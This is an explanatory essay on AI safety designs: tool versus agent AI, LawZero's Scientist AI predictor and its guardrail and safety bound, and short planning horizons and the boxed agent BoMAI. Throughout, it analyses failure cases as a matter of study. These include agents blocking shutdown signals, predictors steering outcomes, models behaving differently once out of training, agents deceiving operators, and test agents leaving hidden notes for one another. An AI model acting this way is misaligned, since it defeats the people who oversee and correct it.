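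Gwern summarizes further concerns about oracles from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). An oracle's idea of "staying inside the box" might change as it learns more about the world. It might manipulate its users into asking easy questions, or make the world simpler so that questions about it are easier to answer. These concerns presuppose an oracle with a lasting interest in answering well, so they don't apply to a program that scores plans for one question and has no goals concerning later ones. But Bostrom also warns that an oracle could give its operator immense power, which the operator might misuse, and this applies to a tool too. Karnofsky had made the same point to Tallinn about his own design.

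People are also unreliable reviewers. Gwern expects them to check less as they trust a tool more, until they follow its advice as mindlessly as some drivers follow satellite navigation. Yudkowsky wrote that he had tried to describe precisely what is gained when a human approves an AI's suggestion, but had made little progress. Part of the gain is that approval removes plans that reviewers can recognize as bad and are willing to reject. This helps a lot when the plan is a route across town, but very little when it is a million lines of code.

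### The slowest step

Even a perfectly safe tool offers little protection if its users replace it with an agent. Gwern argues that they will, because they want results rather than advice. Excellent directions don't by themselves get a passenger to the destination, and an investor can't act in time on tips that are valid for a few microseconds.

The human reviewer also limits how much anyone gains from a faster AI. Suppose review takes a fraction h of the total time, and the AI's part of the work becomes s times faster. By a formula known as Amdahl's law, the whole process becomes

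1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

times faster. If review takes half the time, making the AI 10 times faster speeds up the process by a factor of 1.8, and making it 100 times faster speeds it up by 1.98. No AI can take it past 2. Removing the reviewer would make the process another 11 times faster in the first case and 101 times faster in the second. The better the AI gets, the more the reviewer costs.

Gwern adds that human involvement may not improve the decisions. In "advanced chess", in which people play with a computer's help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later, human players contributed mainly by choosing among the computer's suggestions. From about 2007, mistakes by the human partner, including clicks on the wrong square, increasingly decided games.

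The argument is strong for high-frequency trading and much weaker where review causes little of the delay. If a drug trial takes five years and a committee spends a week deciding whether to start it, removing the committee saves less than 0.5% of the time. Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters can also delay the change, but expects the pressure to persist.

Karnofsky had anticipated part of this. Some people had told him that developers would build agents to gain power before their rivals. He replied that anyone who did so would be ignoring conventional wisdom about safety, and that the remedy was security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents. This answer fits a reckless group with a secret project, but not thousands of ordinary companies that each remove one approval step because it is slow and has rarely caught anything. Yudkowsky had already noted that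 most software acts without first getting a person's approval, as when computers reallocate memory, cars adjust their fuel mix and factory robots move.

### Do agents learn better?

Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because a system that can choose its own data and computation learns more from the same effort. For example, suppose a system must find an unknown threshold between 0 and 1 to within a thousandth, and can learn whether any given point lies above or below it. With randomly chosen points, it needs on the order of 1,000 answers. If it picks each point itself, it can halve the remaining interval every time, so 10 answers are enough (2^10 = 1,024).

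Gwern finds similar choices at every level of machine learning. A network can choose which parts of an image to examine closely and how long to compute before answering a question. Other systems choose the examples it trains on or design the network. The Go program AlphaGo first learned to predict human players' moves, then became superhuman by playing against itself and exploring positions that didn't occur in the human games.

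Most of these choices are compatible with Karnofsky's idea of a tool. When a network chooses which corner of a photograph to examine, the choice affects nothing outside the computer. The same is true of a program that picks its next training example from a fixed collection or plays Go against itself. Gwern's examples give good support for letting a system make decisions about its own computation, but less for giving it a bank account. Acting in the outside world helps most when the necessary data don't exist until somebody acts, as in many laboratory experiments.

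Gwern's essay also gives a "trivial proof" that agents are at least as good as tools. An agent can choose to only communicate, as a tool does, so it does as well as a tool where acting doesn't help and can do better where acting helps. In terms of policy classes, the agent's class contains the tool's class, so the agent's best policy can't be worse than the tool's best policy.

This is correct for the best policies, but a real system has to find a good policy. Gwern states the necessary assumption that the agent has enough data to learn to stop acting where acting doesn't help, and a long enough future to make up for what it loses by exploring. Suppose that giving advice is worth 10 a day and acting is worth 4, but the agent needs 20 days of acting to find this out. Over 100 days it averages 8.8 a day, compared with 10 for a tool that only gives advice. Over 10,000 days it averages 9.988,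 so the loss almost disappears.

A long future doesn't help if mistakes are permanent. Suppose each day of acting also carries a 1 per cent chance of an accident that ends the whole project. The agent has about an 82 per cent chance (0.99^20) of getting through its 20 days of exploration, so it loses about 18 per cent of the expected value, however many days would have followed. Designers could avoid this by letting the agent explore in a simulation or by telling it in advance not to act, but if they tell it not to act, they have chosen the tool's policy themselves.

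The proof also compares systems only on the stated measure. An agent that blocks the shutdown signal delivers more parcels than any planner whose staff refuse the update, so it scores higher. Some of the actions that let an agent outperform a tool are ones people wanted to prevent.

### Services instead of agents

The engineer Eric Drexler accepts much of the case for automation but doesn't expect it to produce one general agent. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) observes that studies of superintelligence usually treat the AI as the mind of a rational agent, an abstraction that began as an idealized model of human decision-makers. Drexler instead proposes "comprehensive AI services", in which developers build many systems for particular tasks, including developing new systems. Together these systems could do anything a general intelligence could, without any one of them having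 goals that cover everything. Agents would be one kind of product among many, and progress wouldn't depend on them.

A delivery company might use one service to plan routes, another to diagnose faults and a third to schedule repairs. The route planner's task ends when it returns a route, so still running next month would not help it complete that task. If the company needs a service that doesn't exist, a development service builds one and people decide whether to adopt it. AI research can also speed up in this way without any system rewriting itself to pursue its own aims.

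This answers Gwern's learning argument better than the economic one. The services can use every technique on Gwern's list inside their own tasks. But a company that has to coordinate twenty services will want to automate the coordination too. If the coordinator is a program that repeatedly queries a planner for the next step to raise profits and then directs the other services to carry it out, the company has built Tallinn's master program from individually harmless parts. Whether services stay safer than an agent therefore depends on the goal and permissions of whatever connects them.

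### From chatbots to agents

The first widely used general AI systems looked a lot like tools. GPT-3, released in 2020, and ChatGPT, released in 2022, could write essays, explain physics and produce computer code, but only when somebody typed a request. This supported Karnofsky's earlier argument that general intelligence needn't come in the form of an agent with a central goal. Producing a plan and carrying it out also proved to be separable in practice, because the same model could display a plan or have a program execute it.

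That separability made it easy to turn chatbots into agents. In 2023 programmers began to wrap language models in *scaffolds*, which are ordinary programs that prompt the model for the next step, carry it out with a web browser or other software, return the result to the model and repeat. A scaffold is Tallinn's master program with a less harmful goal. Developers later trained models directly on long tasks with many actions. By December 2026, OpenAI was offering personal agents called Dots to subscribers who paid $20 a month. According to *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Fortune, 2026), they can browse the web, send email and make purchases on their own initiative through accounts the user connects.

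Karnofsky's forecast that people would wait until they were very confident in the safety of such systems was wrong. OpenAI's warnings about misaligned agent activity show that a leading developer deployed agents without being able to rule out serious misbehaviour. Karnofsky had already revised a related belief in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016). He had once guessed that AI experts had strong reasons to be unconcerned about the risks, and that the distinction between tools and agents was likely one of them, but he changed his mind as he got to know the field better.

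Gwern's economic prediction has held up best. Companies added autonomy as soon as the models were good enough to make it useful, and customers paid for it. The evidence on learning is more mixed. Language models acquired most of their general knowledge by predicting a fixed collection of text, which is a very tool-like way to learn, and reinforcement learning then made them much better at carrying out tasks. Gwern allows for this in the essay, calling reinforcement learning a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch.

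Yudkowsky was right that people wouldn't be able to work out an advanced AI's reasons from its calculations, and the inner workings of large networks are still mostly obscure. He also described the instruction to make suggestions and not do anything as "just more English", far from a safe algorithm, but language models turned out to interpret plain English quite sensibly. If you ask one for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, it will normally understand that you want to survive. This keeps many absurd plans from ranking highest, though a model that understands what people want may still not be disposed to do it.

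Armstrong's prediction hasn't really been tested. Developers turned tools into agents because they and their users wanted agents, so no tool had to recommend the change. Drexler's picture is partly right, since companies sell AI as a service and limit many systems to narrow tasks. But the same general models now perform many different tasks of this kind, and companies increasingly sell agents that carry out several of these tasks in sequence.

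Today's defenders of tool AI no longer claim that developers will build tools by default. In the 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre argued that society should prevent the development of systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence, and build powerful tools instead. The same year, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own. Aguirre acknowledges the commercial pressure that Gwern describes and proposes to overcome it by law. Such a law would have to cover access as well as design, because anyone who can ask a capable planner thousands of questions a day can also write the loop that turns it into an agent.

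## Can a predictor be trained so that it has no stake in outcomes?

Programmers would write the scoring rule of Karnofsky's tool, so they could ensure that it does not depend on what happens when people read the answer. A neural network has no such hand-written rule. Training selects its weights, and if training rewards answers for their effects, it can select a network that chooses its answers for their effects. The Scientist AI proposal tries to prevent this by restricting the training process. Its formal safety argument shows that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor if the product of two quantities is small, but nobody has measured either one.

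*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed a system made of a world model, which generates theories to explain data, and an inference machine, which uses those theories to answer questions. The system could help scientists, or check whether an action proposed by another AI would cause harm. Yoshua Bengio founded the nonprofit LawZero in 2025 to build it. LawZero's *The Scientist AI* divides agency into intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances (the actions open to a system). LawZero aims to increase intelligence while limiting the other two.

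The main component is a *predictor* that takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030", for which the predictor returns 0.05. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the formal argument.

### Recording who said what

A language model trained to continue text can learn to lie, flatter or plead for its life from text in which people do so. Bengio and colleagues would first convert every document into statements that are either true or false, which they call *contextualization*. Direct measurements, program outputs and proven theorems enter the dataset as facts. Nearly everything else enters as a *communication act*, a record that a certain source made a certain claim at a certain time. For example, the dataset would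 record that the Flat Earth Society's FAQ stated in 2025 that the Earth constantly accelerates upward at 9.8 m/s². Whether the claim is true is a *latent variable*, which the predictor has to infer because the dataset doesn't record it.

Suppose the delivery robot sends the technician a message about urgent parcels. The dataset would record that the robot sent it, and the predictor would separately estimate whether any urgent parcels exist. The predictor could learn that such messages often persuade technicians without learning to send them itself. Contextualization changes which question the predictor answers, but it doesn't reduce the predictor's knowledge of manipulation, because forecasting the robot's next message still requires a good model of how persuasion works.

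### The Bayesian target

Training aims at a *posterior*, the probabilities that result from weighting a broad range of possible explanations by a *prior* and updating on the dataset by Bayes' rule.

Suppose the lift is broken on 20 per cent of days. A courier reports a fault on 90 per cent of those days and on 10 per cent of the others. One report raises the probability of a fault to 0.18/(0.18 + 0.08), or about 69 per cent. An independent report from a second, equally reliable courier raises it to 95 per cent. If the second courier is only repeating the first, the probability stays at 69 per cent, so the dataset has to record sources as well as claims.

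The training loss is zero only if every answer equals the posterior. Bengio and colleagues call such answers honest, but the answers can still be wrong if there is too little data or the prior is poor. Nobody can calculate the posterior exactly for a realistic range of explanations. A second trained component, the *Explainer*, therefore proposes a few relevant latent statements, such as "the second courier copied the first". The predictor can then average over them.

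### Shuffling the future

The central requirement is *consequence-invariant training*, which means that no part of training may reward, penalize, rank or select a predictor because of what happens, or would happen, when people use its answers. The predictor may still learn to forecast those consequences.

Bengio and colleagues also define this property formally, using *shuffles* that rearrange possible futures but leave the past and all prior probabilities unchanged. Suppose the company is equally likely to paint its robot red or blue next year, and nothing else depends on the colour. One shuffle swaps red and blue in every possible future. Each predictor has a mirror image, which gives blue the probability that the original gives red. Consequence-invariant training must give a predictor and its mirror image the same loss, and must be equally likely to make matching updates to each.

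If the loss measures distance from the posterior, and the posterior for red is 50 per cent, a predictor that gives red 70 per cent and one that gives it 30 per cent are equally wrong. But if training adds a bonus whenever the company chooses red, a predictor whose forecasts nudge the company towards red scores better than its mirror image, so this training process fails the test.

One of the paper's examples shows how limited the protection can be. A marker moves left or right along a number line. The probability of a step to the right equals the published forecast, as long as the forecast is between 1/4 and 3/4. Swapping left and right is a permitted shuffle, so an invariant predictor that forecasts a right step with probability 3/4 at position −3 must forecast one with probability 1/4 at position 3. It therefore can't steer the marker to position 5 from every position, because that would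 require high forecasts at both −3 and 3. It can still steer the marker to position 0, because the swap leaves 0 in place.

The strength of the protection depends on how many shuffles connect a harmful outcome to other outcomes that are equally probable and can be described in the predictor's questions. Bengio and colleagues call this a critical caveat but don't analyse it. Somebody would still have to find those shuffles for resistance to shutdown.

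### The guardrail

Honest answers can help people do harm, so the system checks each one before releasing it. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin, and the predictor puts the probability at 55 per cent. The system then uses the predictor to estimate the probability of a designated harm if it releases this figure and if it doesn't. The predictor estimates a 30 per cent chance of harm if the figure is released, so the system withholds it.

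The formal rule compares the log-odds of harm with and without an answer, where the log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)). The system withholds any answer that raises the log-odds by a chosen threshold or more. An answer that raised the chance of harm from 1 per cent to 30 per cent, for example, would raise the log-odds by about 3.7.

Small increases can add up. Suppose the threshold is 0.1, the initial chance of harm is 1 in 1,000, and 50 answers each add 0.09. Every answer passes, but the chance of harm rises to about 8 per cent. Bengio and colleagues therefore set a separate limit for the whole deployment, and call a predictor *dangerous* if deploying it behind the guardrail would exceed that limit. They must assume that a perfectly honest predictor would stay within it.

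The guardrail relies on the predictor's own estimates of harm. If the predictor underestimates harm, the guardrail will let its dangerous answers through, so safety depends on how likely training is to produce such a predictor.

### The bound

To estimate this, Bengio and colleagues sort all possible predictors into narrow bands by their training loss. They prove that, at every step of training,

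probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell

*R_shell* is the largest fraction of dangerous networks in any band when the weights are random, before any training. *C_bad* is an upper limit on the factor by which training can increase the dangerous fraction within any band. It doesn't count the movement of predictors from high-loss bands to low-loss ones, which training is supposed to cause.

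Suppose at most one predictor in a trillion is dangerous in each band, and training multiplies this fraction by at most C_bad = 1,000. Then after training, at most one in a billion is dangerous in each band, and therefore overall, however training distributes predictors among the bands. But if C_bad is a trillion, the bound is 1, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1.

The theorem requires only that C_bad is finite, and its proof takes a few lines. Showing that the product is small is harder. Bengio and colleagues say that neither number can be computed directly in practice. Finding many dangerous predictors in one band would show that R_shell is not small, but finding none would not show that it is. The low-loss bands are especially hard to study because a network with random weights almost never predicts well.

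The bound allows dangerous predictors because the restriction doesn't remove them from the policy class. The theorem covers every way of assigning probabilities to the permitted questions, including ways that would help a machine escape its operators. Bengio and colleagues argue that a good predictor would retain enough information to reproduce an ordinary language model's next-word predictions. Consequence-invariance makes training less likely to select a dangerous predictor, but it doesn't limit what the network can represent. A later developer who trained the same network to maximize sales would remove consequence-invariance without changing the network's size or design.

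### Counting goals and counting predictors

In the four-outcome world, 18 of the 24 ways to assign four different rewards favour staying on, whereas Bengio and colleagues expect only a tiny fraction of predictors to be dangerous. Both can be right because they count different things. The power-seeking theorems count the goals for which a procedure avoids shutdown, while the safety bound counts the predictors that would cause a particular harm, whatever the reason, without assuming they have a goal. If training did produce a predictor with a goal in the outside world, the power-seeking count would be relevant to it.

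Thorstad's objection applies to both, since a count is weak evidence about the result of training unless training picks at random. C_bad explicitly corrects for this, while the power-seeking theorems have no such correction. However, the conclusion then depends on the value of C_bad, which nobody knows.

Training that ignores outcomes has no reward setting to rearrange, so Turner and Tadepalli's theorem gives no reason to expect the resulting predictors to favour staying on. But somebody could still choose the training data so that even predictions from the correct posterior would steer people towards a particular result. Bengio and colleagues assume this does not happen.

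### One cause, many errors

The case for a small R_shell is that serious harm requires many errors that fit together. Bengio and colleagues imagine a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, where severe harm requires 100 wrong approvals for each of 100 users. If 1 per cent of predictors made each error, and the errors were independent, the fraction making all 10,000 errors would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000. They stress that the figure is illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence.

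But a single cause can produce all 10,000 errors. A predictor that treats anything in a calm, professional tone as harmless might approve all of these replies. If one in a million predictors in some band does this, R_shell is at least one in a million.

The paper also makes the argument geometrically. One can picture a predictor's errors as an arrow with one coordinate for each question. Predictors in the same band have arrows of similar length that point in different directions. Suppose every direction is equally likely, and 100 of 10,000 coordinates matter for a particular harm. Those coordinates hold 1 per cent of the squared length on average, and the chance that they hold at least 10 per cent is below 1 in 10^150. If 1 coordinate out of 100 matters instead, the chance is about 1 in 800. (The paper's formula puts an upper limit of about 1 in 1,400 on this second figure, which is too low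 because two of its terms are the wrong way round. The main theorem doesn't depend on the formula.)

The number of independent ways to err therefore matters more than the number of questions, and it may be far smaller. A network uses the same weights for all its answers, so its errors on similar questions tend to occur together. Bengio and colleagues accept that their estimate can collapse if harmful errors lie in directions that many predictors share.

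A learned optimizer would be an especially worrying common cause, because it could predict accurately in general and underestimate harm only where doing so served its objective. Bengio and colleagues reply that its influence would have to appear in the stated explanations or else raise the loss. But the loss may hardly change if the errors are rare. If safety questions carry 1 per cent of the weight in training, and the predictor errs on one in a million of them, the errors affect one part in 100 million of the total weight.

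Such a rule needn't be very complicated either. If we assume, roughly, that each extra bit of description halves a rule's frequency among random networks, a rule that takes 40 extra bits occurs about once in a trillion networks. A C_bad of a billion would then raise the limit to one in a thousand.

Consequence-invariance removes the most obvious reason for C_bad to be that large, because training never rewards a predictor for bringing about particular outcomes. But C_bad could still be that large indirectly, because a compact search procedure may be a good way to answer many different questions.

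### Forecasts that influence what they forecast

LawZero illustrates another problem using the example of a footballer who plays for Brazil and has to predict the match result. The player can make an accurate prediction by forecasting a loss and then playing badly. A predictor can similarly influence outcomes because people act on its forecasts.

Suppose the delivery company asks how likely its staff are to leave the robot on tonight. If the screen shows 60 per cent, they feel unsure and leave it on 60 per cent of the time. If it shows 99 per cent, they consider the matter settled and leave it on 99 per cent of the time. Both forecasts are accurate once published, but the average squared error is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for the first and 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099 for the second.

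A developer who kept the version with the smallest errors in use would therefore favour the one whose forecasts keep the robot on, without intending to. A version whose forecasts led staff to switch the robot off on 99 per cent of nights would score equally well, so this kind of selection favours versions that make people predictable.

Stuart Armstrong had earlier proposed a *counterfactual oracle* to deal with this. A random event occasionally hides the oracle's answer from everyone, and only the hidden answers are scored against what then happens. Because nobody reads those answers, they can't influence the result. If staff who see no forecast leave the robot on 70 per cent of the time, the best answer is 70 per cent. The drawback is that the forecast describes what staff do when they haven't seen it, even on nights when they read it and behave differently. The 2025 Scientist AI proposal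 likewise suggested predicting what would happen if the AI didn't exist or had no effect.

The 2026 design allows the predictor to forecast the effects of its own answers. It treats publication as an intervention and looks for a figure q that the predictor would still give assuming the system publishes q. Here both 60 and 99 per cent qualify. The scaffold around the predictor must choose between them using explicit rules that people can audit. The choice still influences the staff, but it no longer depends on a hidden preference in the network.

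Developers must also choose among *checkpoints*, the versions of a network saved during training, using only the fixed dataset. They may record the results of deployment and add them to the dataset for a later training run, but they may not keep or discard a version because of its results. This rules out some ordinary precautions, such as discarding a predictor because its answers led to an accident and training others until the accidents stop.

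Choosing once among trained predictors based on their results matters less than giving them constant feedback on results during training. If a company trains eight predictors independently and keeps the one that performs best when deployed, the chance of keeping a dangerous one rises at most eightfold, from, say, one in a billion to eight in a billion. Feedback at each of a million training steps could raise it much more.

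### Knowledge the predictor does not state

A network may represent a fact internally and still give an answer that doesn't reflect it. For example, the predictor might represent that a software update blocks the shutdown signal but give this a probability of 2 per cent. Researchers call the problem of getting such facts out of a network *eliciting latent knowledge*.

Bengio and colleagues offer a partial answer. The Explainer must state its reasons in ordinary language, the predictor assigns each of them a probability, and those probabilities determine the averaged answer. Training penalizes inconsistent probabilities. Suppose the predictor gives a 70 per cent chance that a technician's warning is reliable, a 90 per cent chance of a fault if it is, and a 20 per cent chance if it isn't. The probability of a fault should then be 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 69 per cent, so training would penalize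 a direct answer of 30 per cent.

In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) ran this kind of check on seven language models, none of which had received Scientist AI training. Each model gave the direct answer and its components in separate conversations, so it couldn't adjust one answer to fit another. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were the most consistent, with average gaps of 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points. Four models, including GPT-6.1 Sol to a small degree, had inconsistencies that persisted when Potash reworded the questions. In every model, larger gaps tended to go with larger errors (correlations of 0.40 to 0.62), so the check can flag unreliable answers even when the true answer is unknown.

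Some current models are thus already close to consistent on such questions, but consistency doesn't guarantee honesty. A predictor would pass a consistency check if it underestimated harm by matching amounts in its direct answer and in every component. Bengio and colleagues also accept that a network may hold beliefs that it can't express in language. They argue that the safety bound doesn't require fully solving this problem, because such beliefs are dangerous only if they lead to coordinated errors. The argument therefore still depends on the size of R_shell and C_bad.

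### Agents built on the predictor

The safety argument covers only goals that arise inside the predictor. It leaves out deliberate misuse, honest mistakes, hostile questions and interactions between predictors. It also leaves out agents that use the predictor to choose actions, although such agents may have the largest market.

In an April 2026 interview with podcast host Robert Wiblin, Bengio described how to build such an agent. A program uses the predictor to estimate how likely each action is to achieve the user's goal and a safety goal, then chooses an action based on those estimates. Bengio believes similar mathematics can provide similar guarantees for the agent, but the 2026 paper doesn't include that argument.

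An honest predictor doesn't remove the incentive in this setting. A program that ranks the delivery company's plans by deliveries will still select the update that blocks the shutdown signal, unless the safety goal or the guardrail rules it out. If the designers defined harm only as injury to people, the update may pass.

Bengio and colleagues leave the definition of harm to the designers. They say that a definition able to withstand optimization would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself, but that theirs needn't be perfect because it affects only the guardrail and the analysis. This is reasonable for a predictor that answers questions, but an agent that searches thousands of plans for the best one the guardrail will allow is optimizing against the definition.

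Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, treat the predictor as one safeguard among several. If an agent proposes a software patch, the predictor estimates whether the patch will fix the fault, interrupt an essential service or create a new weakness. Separate controls restrict the agent's permissions, verify its targets and refer doubtful cases to people.

One of their examples also shows why a predictor without memory might still coordinate its answers over time. During cybersecurity tests in 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to work independently left notes for one another in a shared service for installing software. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The proposed predictor keeps no record between questions, but a scaffold that stored its answers and included them in later questions would give it an external memory.

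### What exists so far

The 2026 paper specifies what contextualization must achieve but gives no complete algorithm for it. It also leaves open how to approximate the posterior efficiently, how to build a practical training process that meets the formal definition of consequence-invariance, and how to estimate R_shell for a particular threat. Its design doesn't start from an existing language model, though Bengio and colleagues suggest that experiments that start from one could provide some evidence. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), LawZero's announcement of the paper, describes experiments to test the assumptions only as proposals.

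In one published LawZero experiment, researchers masked some of the internal activations of existing models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, or added random noise to them. The models could easily detect which sentence the change had affected. Developers sometimes use such masking during training, so the masking might let a model tell that it is in training. This makes it more plausible that a learned optimizer could behave well in training and differently afterwards, but the experiment didn't test the proposed predictor.

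*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, an outside critique, predicts that Scientist AI will suffer the same alignment failures as agents, and questions whether an AI that can't model itself could still predict the world. The 2026 design partly avoids the second problem by letting the predictor model the effects of its own answers. Wiblin reports a concern that leading models are advancing so fast that Scientist AI may arrive too late to matter. By the time of his report, LawZero had raised about $35 million from philanthropists, while a frontier model would cost billions. Bengio answers that the stakes justify trying several approaches, and that companies could use the predictor as a guardrail long before anyone builds an agent from it.

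According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. The demonstrations could show whether the predictor is accurate and catches harmful actions that other monitors miss, but they could not confirm a risk as low as one in a billion. Even if LawZero trained 1,000 predictors independently and could tell that none was dangerous, it could only conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the chance of producing a dangerous one is below about 3 in 1,000.

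## Do short planning horizons and weaker optimization help?

Scientist AI is designed to keep outcomes out of training entirely. Milder restrictions let an agent pursue outcomes but limit it to planning a short way ahead or choosing a fairly good action instead of the best one. A short planning horizon removes the reason to prepare for later gains, but it doesn't make an agent accept shutdown. Weaker optimization can limit how often an agent does something disastrous, provided the agent draws its actions from a source that rarely produces disastrous ones.

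### Looking a few steps ahead

In the four-outcome world, the agent chooses between "off" and s1, then between B and s2, then between C and D. So far it has searched the whole tree before its first move. Suppose it now searches only a few steps ahead from its current state and scores every state beyond that as zero.

With one step of search, the agent at s0 compares the reward for "off" with zero, so it avoids "off" whenever that reward is negative, which is half the time. With two steps, it also sees B and compares "off" with the better of B and zero. If B is negative, the agent again compares "off" with zero and avoids it half the time. If B is positive, the agent avoids "off" three-quarters of the time. Overall, it avoids "off" 1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 3/4 = 5/8 of the time. With three steps, the agent sees everything.

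| Steps of search | Share of reward functions for which the agent avoids "off" | Average reward it ends up with |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 5/8 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 3/4 | 0.60 |

These are also the first three rounds of value iteration, a standard algorithm that starts with a rough value for each state and looks one step further ahead in each round. Turner and Tadepalli conjecture that, under mild conditions, value iteration tends to produce power-seeking policies after a long but finite time. Three rounds are enough to produce that tendency here.

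Shallow search limits an agent only if it has no other source of foresight. Chess programs, for example, look some moves ahead and then score the resulting positions with a learned function. If accurate learned values replace the zeros in the four-outcome world, an agent that searches one step ahead compares "off" with the best of B, C and D, and again avoids "off" three-quarters of the time. A crude estimate gives the same result. The best of the three rewards averages 1/2, and an agent that uses only this average avoids "off" whenever the reward for "off" is below 1/2, which also happens three-quarters of the time. Shortening the search at run time therefore achieves little if training has already stored the results of a longer search in the network's weights.

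### Discounting the future

A discount factor shortens the horizon gradually. Suppose that each end state pays its reward at every step from the agent's arrival onwards, forever. The payments from "off" start one step after s0, those from B after two steps, and those from C or D after three. Compared with "off", B therefore counts γ times as much, and C and D count γ² times as much. The share of reward functions for which the agent avoids "off" works out as

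1/2 + γ/8 + γ²/12 + γ³/24

This approaches 3/4 as γ approaches 1 and 1/2 as γ approaches 0. It is 0.71 for γ = 0.9 and 113/192 (about 0.59) for γ = 0.5.

A share of 1/2 means that the agent is indifferent to shutdown on average over goals, not that it complies. A very impatient agent in effect compares "off" with zero, because everything else is too far away to matter, so its choice depends on whether the reward for shutdown is positive or negative. If all the rewards lie between 0 and 1, an agent with γ = 0.5 avoids "off" for only 28 per cent of reward functions, because shutdown gives the earliest reward. If they all lie between −1 and 0, it avoids "off" for 93 per cent, because staying on postpones the loss. A patient agent avoids "off" for three-quarters of reward functions in both cases.

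With a shorter planning horizon, a smaller reward is enough to make the robot comply, but the designers still have to offer one. Suppose that by hiding from the technician tonight, the delivery robot could stay on every evening from now on and make 7 extra deliveries each time. A one-off reward for stopping has to exceed 7/(1 − γ) to outweigh this, where γ is the discount factor per evening. That threshold is 700 deliveries for γ = 0.99 but only 14 for γ = 0.5.

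### A shorter horizon as a smaller policy class

Shortening the horizon also shrinks the policy class, even if the network stays the same size. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, fix the states, actions and reward function, and let the transition probabilities vary. For each discount factor they collect every policy that is optimal in at least one of the resulting worlds. They prove three things about this set:

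- At γ = 0 it contains exactly one policy, the one that always takes the highest immediate reward (provided there are no ties).
- Raising γ never removes a policy from the set.
- For some γ below 1 it contains at least |A|^(|S| − 2) policies, where |A| is the number of actions and |S| the number of states, as long as the best available reward isn't the same in every state.

For the delivery robot, with 5 actions and 1,000 states, the set grows from one policy to at least 5^998, or one in 25 of its deterministic policies.

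The proof of the second result uses a slowed-down world. If a policy is optimal for an agent with γ = 0.5, it is also optimal for an agent with γ = 0.9 in a copy of that world where, on average, nothing happens on eight steps out of nine. So the number of steps an agent looks ahead means little unless we know how much it can do in each step. For example, an agent that plans one second ahead may be harmless in a warehouse but dangerous on a stock exchange, where it can do much more in that second.

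Jiang and colleagues studied short planning horizons as a way to avoid overfitting, not power-seeking. An agent that learns a model of its world from a few observations makes errors, and long plans compound them. In experiments on 1,000 randomly generated worlds with 10 states and 2 actions each, the best planning horizon was often shorter than the horizon used to evaluate the agent, and it grew as the agent got more data. Short planning thus sacrifices little performance while an agent's model is poor. As the model improves, developers give up more performance by keeping the horizon short.

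The result also depends on a fixed reward function. If rewards could vary along with the transitions, every policy could be optimal at every discount factor. The power-seeking theorems instead fix the transitions and vary the reward function, so a small set of potentially optimal policies doesn't imply that only a small share of reward functions favor seeking power. The single policy left at γ = 0 may well drive away from the technician, if driving away earns the highest immediate reward.

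### A short goal inside a sealed room

A short horizon gives firmer protection when it ends before a physical barrier opens. In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) describe a theoretical agent built this way, called BoMAI ("Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence"). It runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. At each step it prints text, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. The agent maximizes only the total reward of the current episode. To leave, the operator presses a button that ends the episode before the door opens, and any unused steps earn a reward of zero.

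The agent can affect the outside world only through what the operator does after leaving, and by then all the rewards it optimizes for are final. Acquiring money or machines outside would not increase those rewards, even if the agent knew how to do it. In the causal diagrams of Everitt and colleagues, no path runs from the agent's actions through the outside world to a reward in the current episode.

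Inside the room, the agent still has some familiar incentives. If an episode has 100 steps that earn an average reward of 0.5 each, the agent loses 20 in expected reward if the operator leaves after 60, so it has a reason to keep the operator there. A time limit on episodes caps this incentive. The agent also has a reason to give answers that convince the operator, whether or not they are right. Cohen and colleagues consider such deception fixable because it isn't catastrophic. Once a faulty answer is discovered, better-informed operators can return and ask the agent for the best argument against its next proposal.

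A harder problem is that the agent has to learn how its rewards arise. One world-model might predict that the reward is the number the operator types, while another might predict that it is whatever number ends up in the computer's memory. Both fit the agent's experience perfectly as long as nobody has tampered with the memory. But under the second model, the agent could expect more reward from tricking the operator into starting a process in the outside world that later alters the memory.

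Cohen and colleagues therefore give less prior probability to world-models that use more memory during an episode. Each extra memory cell multiplies the prior by β, a number between 0 and 1, so at β = 0.5 ten extra cells divide it by 1,024. A model that treats the outside world as frozen until the door opens needs less memory than one that keeps track of events outside. Their main theorem is that the agent will, from some point on, always plan with a model in which influencing the outside world brings no reward, with a probability that approaches 1 as β approaches 0.

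The theorem assumes that the true environment is among the agent's models, that every sufficiently accurate model of the harmful type needs more memory than the true one, that the room leaks nothing, and that nobody tampers with the computer. The evidence for the memory assumption is thin. It comes from a public leaderboard for reinforcement-learning tasks, where memory use among above-median programs grew with the size of the environment. The theorem also sets no limit on how long the agent may take to settle on a harmless model. BoMAI cannot be run, because it would have to simulate the whole world and many alternatives to it.

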